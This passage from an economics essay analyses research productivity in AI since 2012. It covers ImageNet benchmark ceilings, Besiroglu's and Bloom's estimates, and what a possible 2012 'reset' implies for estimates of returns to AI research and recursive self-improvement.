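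The data begin with AlexNet, so they don't cover earlier research on hand-designed vision systems. That research very likely depended less on capital, because support vector machines gained speed but no accuracy from GPUs. If the switch to neural networks raised c, it also changed how quickly effort could grow, because a laboratory can buy more chips in a year but needs several years to train a researcher. According to Stanford HAI, global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, far faster than any count of researchers.

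A rough calculation suggests that a headcount could miss most of the growth in research effort after 2012. In the years just after AlexNet, training compute grew 4.3-fold a year and NeurIPS submissions grew 15% a year. Using the lower of the two combined estimates for each exponent, the growth in compute would have made progress about 24% faster each year and the growth in researchers about 4% faster, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. This calculation applies results for individual teams to a whole field, and training compute is an imperfect substitute for the compute used in experiments.

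Besiroglu and colleagues argue that a higher c would raise growth permanently if deep learning spread through research in general. Faster technical progress makes the economy richer, a richer economy invests in more computers, and these speed up research again. In their model, long-run technological growth is

(a + c) / (β − c) · population growth

With β = 0.5 and a = 0.4, which they consider consistent with earlier studies, raising computing's share of research costs from 10% to 34% increases this from 1.0 to 2.1 times population growth. Such a permanent change would count as a reset if effort were measured in researchers. If effort included compute, a faster rise in research input would explain much of the acceleration.

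## How fast research productivity fell after 2012

Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by research input. NeurIPS submissions rose almost sevenfold between 2012 and 2020, so if each researcher had kept producing as much progress as before, benchmark results should have been improving several times as fast by 2020. Where they were not, research productivity must have fallen. However, figures that begin in 2012 may exaggerate the fall because they start in an unusually good period.

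### Computer chips and the effective number of researchers

The standard method comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. Less able researchers earn less, so they add less to this number, and money spent on equipment counts as the number of workers it could have hired.

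Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown 35% a year. From 1971 to 2014, the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. That is a fall of 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years. In their 2017 working paper, the fall is between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how they add up spending across the industry, and about 350-fold if they count only Intel's spending.

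When progress is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort grows. The rate of the fall therefore mainly reflects how fast the field expanded, and a fast fall does not have to mean that ideas are running out quickly. To measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, Bloom and colleagues divide the rate at which productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves, which gives the β of the idea production function. β is 0.2 for chips (7/35) and 3.4 for the whole American economy. Chip research had much milder diminishing returns than the economy, but its productivity fell faster because companies expanded it so quickly.

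These figures assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas at a given moment (λ = 1). Bloom and colleagues argue that wages already account for differences in talent, and that crowding changes the size of the decline but not its direction. Crowding may be worse in machine learning. *Position* (2024), which calls on the field to publish negative results, argues that the field is inefficient because it has so many researchers, and that they waste a lot of computing power on ideas others have already tried.

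### Besiroglu's estimate for machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu applied this approach to AI in his 2020 master's dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* He compared progress on 93 benchmarks with the number of people publishing on each subject. According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, he counted authors using arXiv and Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and 56 of the benchmarks were for computer vision. The number of vision authors rose about tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up. He found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items).

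Besiroglu's estimates of the fall in research productivity range from 4% to 26%. These figures only make sense as annual rates, because ten times as many authors with no faster progress would mean a total fall of 90%. Even if crowding were severe (λ = 0.5), the total fall would be 68%. At 4% a year, productivity halves in 17 years. At 26% a year, it halves in 2.3 years, far faster than in any of the cases Bloom and colleagues studied.

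Growth in the number of authors alone would produce about the upper figure. If the number of authors rose tenfold in eight years and progress stayed steady, productivity would fall by 25% a year. At 4% a year, a tenfold fall would take 56 years. The lower estimates must therefore reflect slower growth in authors, some acceleration in progress or an allowance for crowding. Besiroglu's model included both crowding (λ) and the effect of building on earlier work (β). He and his co-authors later pointed out in their study of idea production that the two are hard to estimate separately.

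Measuring research input by counting authors can understate or overstate the fall in productivity. The count leaves out compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that training compute explains 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet. If research input included compute, it would have grown faster and productivity would have fallen further. But the count also treats researchers who merely changed subject or method as new effort, which overstates the fall.

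### Benchmarks with a ceiling

One objection is that gains have to slow as scores approach 100%, however productive researchers are. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found that many of 1,688 vision and language benchmarks quickly approached saturation. An average over such benchmarks will show falling productivity even if research on new tasks is going well.

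The ImageNet contest allows a rough test of how much the ceiling matters. The table divides each period's average yearly progress by the average number of NeurIPS submissions and scales the results so that 2010 to 2011 equals 1. The last two columns use the log of the error above the lowest possible error, which is estimated at 0.3% if only errors from wrong labels are unavoidable and 1.9% if errors from ambiguous photographs are too.

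| Progress per submission | Percentage points | Log error | Log error above 0.3% | Log error above 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2011–2012 (AlexNet) | 3.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 2012–2015 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 2015–2017 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Fall from 2012–2015 to 2015–2017 | 91% | 73% | 71% | 36% |

Much of the apparent fall in the first column comes from the scale, since error cannot drop by four points a year once it is below 4%. Productivity still falls by 73% when measured with log error, which avoids this problem. If error has a floor of 1.9%, the fall is only half as large.

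If progress per submission had stayed at its 2012 to 2015 rate, the larger field of 2016 and 2017 would have cut error by 58% a year, from 3.6% to about 0.6%. Error actually fell to 2.25%. An error of 0.6% was possible if the only unavoidable errors came from wrong labels, but if the lowest achievable error was 1.9%, no amount of research could have kept measured productivity constant.

An index that keeps adding new tests avoids the ceiling. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built one from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. It rises when a record improves or when researchers introduce a new benchmark, and it has doubled every two and a half to three years. But a larger field produces more benchmarks, so the index can rise because there are more researchers, even if they are not making faster progress on any one task.

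### What a series that begins in 2012 can show

The trend in the ImageNet table depends on the starting date. With the first row included, progress per submission rose about fivefold around 2012 and then fell back, on the log scale, to slightly above its old level, which is consistent with a temporary reset. The last two periods alone show only the fall, which looks like a collapse in productivity. The size of the rise is very uncertain because the earlier level comes from a single pair of contests and NeurIPS submissions cover all of machine learning.

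A series that starts in 2012 cannot show whether productivity was returning to normal or continuing an earlier steady decline, because productivity would fall from the first year in either case. The rate of the fall does little to distinguish the two, because effort also grew quickly, which alone lowers productivity.

Bloom and colleagues conclude that in some fields ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later. In research on cancer as a whole and on breast cancer, they found that years of life saved per publication or clinical trial rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell. Data from 1985 onwards would have shown only the fall.

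"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also considers whether new product lines could make up for falling productivity in old ones, as deep learning may have done for AI. They have not done so for the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, despite all the new industries of that period. A single field could still have a recovery in productivity that is too small or too short to affect the national average.

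Douglas and Verstyuk have some of the earlier data that a test for AI would need. Their annual counts of AI papers and patents go back several decades, as does their estimate of American computing capacity. They model output as

output = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

where K is computing capacity, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in work, and A is productivity. They set the exponents from the share of research companies' income that goes to wages, not by fitting the formula to AI progress. The formula fits reasonably well over five decades, and the "AI winters", periods of low funding and enthusiasm, do not stand out.

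If A is constant, output grows only as fast as the inputs. By Bloom's definition, productivity would still be falling, since steady growth would require ever more people and computers. A reset would appear as a rise in A. Papers and patents generally grew more slowly than the formula predicts, but benchmark results grew faster, which at first sight suggests that A rose.

The more likely explanation is that the formula underestimates how much AI's computing capacity grew. It assumes that AI's share of all computing stayed constant, but Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI's computing capacity doubled every six months, as training compute did, the exponent of 0.2 would make output double every two and a half years even with no additional researchers. That is about as fast as the benchmark index grew, so A would not need to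 have risen. But the compute used in one training run can grow faster than a field's total capacity, so this calculation may overestimate the growth in capacity.

The benchmark data in this study also cover a short period, with 12 yearly observations for ImageNet and 14 for the index. Only the chess ratings go back well before 2012, and early chess programs did not use machine learning.

A proper test would need one measure of progress that covers about ten years on each side of the change. PASCAL VOC, the telephone speech tests and the translation contest all have results from before neural networks took over, and researchers could run later systems on the same test material, as IBM did with its 2003 calls. They would also need to estimate the compute used in experiments and count everyone who worked on the task by any method, including the designers of Fisher vectors and phrase tables.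 Counting only deep learning authors would put effort before 2012 close to zero and make the productivity figure meaningless.

### Larger teams, longer reference lists and two insiders

Indirect evidence comes from how researchers work. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it, so they may specialise and work in larger teams. In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (2024), Charlie Harrison looked for this "burden of knowledge" in AI papers from 1983 to 2023. He used 5,186 papers from twelve long-established journals and conferences, and 1,422 papers from arXiv with more than 15 citations. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and rose faster on arXiv.

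Harrison took this as good evidence that progress had come to require more knowledge. A reader objected that students now have to publish more papers, which they can do by collaborating more, and that citation customs may also have changed. Harrison conceded that his wording had been too strong and called the evidence a weak addition to what other fields had already shown. The main training techniques of 2006 to 2015 also came from teams of two to five people, so important ideas did not yet require larger teams. If researchers now list contributors more generously, Besiroglu's count of authors will also overstate the growth in effort.

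François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, wrote in December 2017 that vision and speech had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017. Gary Marcus quoted him a few weeks later in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. Chollet's dates fit the ImageNet contest if its error floor was low, but they were slightly early for speech, where progress on Switchboard slowed only after 2017. He was describing problems that deep learning had already transformed, so his remark was not a forecast for language models, which improved greatly in the following years.

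Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, gave a later date in a November 2025 interview, calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected research to become more important again. If he is right, Besiroglu's data fall almost entirely within the age of research, with no normal period before or after for comparison. The division is one participant's recollection, but the falling share of algorithms in later ImageNet gains is consistent with it. His division also suggests a problem for measures of productivity after 2020, since dividing progress by the number of authors credits them with gains that came from larger training runs.

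### The case against harder ideas

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* (Asterisk, 2025) argues that Bloom and colleagues misread their own evidence because they infer the number of ideas from economic results such as crop yields. If plant breeders develop better seeds but farmers do not buy them, yields stagnate even though research is as productive as ever.

Asterisk relies mainly on a 2025 study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead. The average American firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, although the figures vary too much to be sure of an increase. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, have tripled per dollar of research. But the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, and Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms.

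Weak competition may explain slow economic growth well, but it hardly applies to AI benchmarks. A better network improves the ImageNet record as soon as its designers submit it, whether or not anyone buys it. Weak competition is also unlikely to explain an 18-fold fall in chip research productivity.

Patents and papers are also doubtful measures of progress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity and finds that they do not rise and fall together. It cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's finding that the number of scientific publications has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat. Each AI researcher could likewise be publishing more papers while contributing less to progress on any benchmark.

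Another objection is that researchers may have changed their goals. What's New Under the Sun argues that research on corn has grown 6-fold to 20-fold, so the share aimed at higher yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% to keep productivity constant. This argument is weaker for ImageNet, because a vision researcher can move to another task within months. NeurIPS submissions were only 1.7 times as high in 2016 and 2017 as in the three years before, so if the share of work relevant to ImageNet fell by 42%, effort on the contest did not grow. Even then, productivity would have fallen, because the yearly rate of progress in log error fell by more than half. A change of goals would therefore explain only part of the decline.

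Critics also dispute whether progress should be measured as a percentage. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn between 1980 and 2008. Research effort stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, so the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% as yields went from 100 bushels to 150. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas had become harder to find, while their critics would say that the same effort still produced the same gain.

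The equivalent measure for ImageNet is the yearly increase in the number of images a system labels per mistake. Images labelled per mistake rose by 7.2 a year from 2012 to 2015 and by 8.3 a year from 2015 to 2017, so absolute progress sped up slightly. Submissions grew faster than progress, so progress per submission fell by 33%, compared with 73% when progress is measured in log error. On the absolute scale, productivity in the later period was still more than ten times its level in 2010 to 2011. The choice between absolute and proportional progress therefore affects the size of the reset more than whether productivity fell afterwards.

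## What the transition implies for estimates of returns to AI research

Research productivity can fall for decades without slowing progress, as it did for computer chips, if research effort grows fast enough. If AI systems took over AI research, each improvement in AI would add to that effort by increasing the supply of researchers. Progress would then speed up or slow down depending on the returns to research, r. Most estimates of r for AI use data from after 2012, so a reset in that year could have distorted them.

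### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, c. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many of them, so effort is E = c · A. Epoch AI puts this into the idea production function, which becomes

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as A rises. In the model, A reaches infinity in a finite time. If r is below 1, growth slows as A rises. With λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 18% less time at r = 1.4 and 15% more at r = 0.83.

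The threshold at r = 1 is less sharp in practice than in theory. Each doubling takes only about 4% longer than the last at r = 0.95, and about 3% less time at r = 1.05, so it would take many doublings to tell the two cases apart. Progress can also be fast while it is slowing down. In an example from Forethought where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

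### Epoch AI's estimates

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming is a method for problems such as scheduling. The last column gives the range that covers 90% of the probability, except for Stockfish, where it gives the standard error.

| Field | Period | Efficiency growth divided by effort growth | Best estimate of r | Range |
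|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | ± 0.15 |

Each of the first four estimates uses a single average rate of progress. For vision, that rate is the nine-month doubling time from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of ImageNet networks, which covers only the period after the change of method. One number cannot determine three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so the researchers started with very broad assumptions, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated them with that one rate. They also chose the assumptions so that steady exponential growth in both efficiency and effort was the typical case. The range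 of 0.82 to 2.42 therefore makes little allowance for a reset.

The measure of effort is at least as doubtful. Erdil and colleagues counted authors of papers labeled both "computer vision" and "deep learning" in the database OpenAlex. The growth rates give an r of 1.45 only if this count grew by about 89% a year. Submissions to CVPR grew by only 21% a year from 2014 to 2022, and using them to measure effort would give an r of about 4.9. Much of the gap presumably comes from vision researchers who switched to deep learning. The narrow count makes r too low and a reset makes it too high, and nobody knows how closely the two errors cancel.

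The Stockfish estimate is much better because it uses 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI gives it the most weight. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4, which is badly wrong if the better estimate of 0.83 is right. With an r of 0.83, that growth in tests could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, and the rest was temporary. Some of that temporary growth came from the 2020 switch to neural networks, which the better estimate accounts for.

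Even the Stockfish estimate is little more than one standard error below the threshold. Developers may also run more tests when the research looks promising, which would bias r in an unknown direction. The same problem affects the vision estimate, because deep learning's success attracted researchers.

### How much a reset could distort r

The following example is the author's own, with round numbers that come from no dataset. Let λ and β both be 0.5, so the true r is 1, and let effort grow at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year. In the steady state, efficiency also grows at 0.5 a year. A reset then doubles θ, which raises the growth of efficiency to 1.0. After t years, efficiency relative to its starting level is

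A = (2 · e^(0.25t) − 1)²

An analyst who has data only from the years after the reset and assumes a steady state estimates returns by dividing the average growth in efficiency by the growth in effort.

| Years of data after the reset | Growth of efficiency in the final year's last moments | Average growth | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.31 |
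| 16 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.17 |

After eight years the estimate is about 1.3, so the analyst predicts acceleration when the true value implies steady growth. A reset that made efficiency grow five times as fast would raise the eight-year estimate to about 1.75. The bias is easy to detect with yearly data, because leaving out the first four of the eight years lowers the estimate to 1.13. This check is impossible for vision because only one average rate is available.

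The example assumes the reset changed only θ. If deep learning also lowered β, then r did rise, and at least part of the higher estimate is correct.

### Whether to count the reset

On one reading, estimates from after 2012 overstate the returns within a settled method. In the example, ten years of data would give an r of 1.26. If the vision estimate had the same proportional bias, the corrected figure would be about 1.14 instead of 1.44. The lower figure is better for a forecast in which AI researchers mainly refine existing networks, though the size of the correction depends on the example's invented reset.

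The other reading is that resets recur, so a long-run figure should include them. If θ doubled every eight years in the example, efficiency would grow by 0.67 a year on average, and the ratio of growth rates would be 1.35. The analyst's 1.3 would then be about right. If θ doubled every 26 years, the time from the paper that popularized backpropagation to AlexNet, the ratio would be 1.11. One transition is too little evidence to choose between these frequencies.

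When AI systems do research on fixed hardware, the cause of the resets matters as well as their frequency. A reset should count toward r only if research effort produces it. The last reset needed decades of growth in computing power and chips that gamers had paid for, and more research on neural networks in 1995 could not have supplied either. Forethought concedes that researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that fixed hardware would offer no new scale.

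AI researchers might instead find a reset that needs no new hardware. Forethought suggests they could move to a method that needs fewer experiments, perhaps designing systems explicitly instead of training them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, adds that researchers have had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of limited compute, because compute kept growing. Many such algorithms could remain undiscovered.

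Evidence from current systems is less encouraging. The economists cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but stalled after a few thousand dollars of spending, while returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. This was one run on one narrow task, but it suggests that the agents were better at making easy improvements than at finding new sources of them.

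### Compute as a bottleneck

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that all these estimates rest on poor data. Counting the papers in one subfield leaves out ideas from others, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition research and are now used in language models. Estimates that count only the staff and computers of leading companies omit universities. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at these companies, so a broader count would raise the estimate of r.

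Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while language models became more efficient at a rate of about 1.1. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, based on a guess at its share of research spending. With that weight, research effort grew at 1.15 a year, which makes r just under 1.

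Their most important objection is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. Let K be the compute available for experiments, L the work of human or AI researchers, and ε the weight of compute:

E = K^ε · L^(1 − ε)

If K is fixed, only L grows as AI systems become more efficient. Progress then accelerates only if

(1 − ε) · r > 1

With ε at about two-thirds, r would have to exceed 3. This is equivalent to dividing every estimate by three and comparing the result with 1. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall below 1, including the one for vision, which drops from 1.44 to 0.48.

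A factor of three may be too large for vision. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates for 2012 to 2021 imply that computing should make up about 35% of research costs, and that weight lowers the estimate of 1.44 only to 0.94. But if experiments and researchers cannot substitute for each other at all, fixed compute would eventually stop the acceleration no matter how high r was.

The main disagreement is over whether experiments need less compute as software improves. If doubling efficiency allows twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the effective value of K grows with A, and the threshold returns to 1. Efficiency gains don't allow more experiments if researchers must always test ideas near the largest scale. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest that small tests can badly underestimate an important idea, which supports Ho and Whitfill's position. They propose randomly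 assigning compute budgets to researchers to test directly how much innovation depends on the budget.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the idea production function applies to such extreme cases. Economists designed it for economies where effort grows by a few percent a year. With enough AI researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to be made in sequence.

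### Forethought's higher range

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, are more optimistic about r. They start from estimates such as Epoch AI's 1.4 and adjust them upward for two reasons. Improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, multiply the gains from training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures don't measure, might double it again. Their best guess is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware.

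They apply a smaller discount than Ho and Whitfill because they expect AI researchers to find ways around the shortage of compute. These researchers could write experiments with fewer bugs, stop unpromising ones early and extrapolate from small runs. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known design will improve with scale is easier than discovering which new design will work best at that scale.

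The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the starting figure may already include a reset. Dividing the range of 1 to 4 by three instead would give 0.3 to 1.3. Acceleration would then be unlikely unless the true value is near the top of the range.

### The 2026 calibration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets r at about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips all triple each year. Like the vision estimate, it assumes a steady state, and it lists measurements outside that state as future work. The steady-state assumption may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster.

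The paper also asks how much a more capable AI system adds to research, instead of simply treating efficiency as a number of workers. It measures capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Comparing systems on this index suggests that a 1% gain in efficiency has the same effect on capability as 0.065 index points. The condition for acceleration is then

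r · 6.5 · (proportional gain in research effort per index point) > 1

At r = 1, each point must add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, reported that using a recent model made them four times as productive. Even if the whole gain came over those 16 points, it would be about 9% per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and total research effort rises by less than the engineers' productivity.

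They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the gain per point is probably rising. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The conclusion depends heavily on r. The paper cites several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the table shows what each would imply if effort still tripled every year.

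| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small scale) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.1 | 7% |

The reported 9% would already be enough for acceleration with the highest estimate, but with the lowest, the gain per point would have to be almost five times as large. The first two rows come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found faster progress at larger scale, so the lower figures may be more relevant if compute stops growing.
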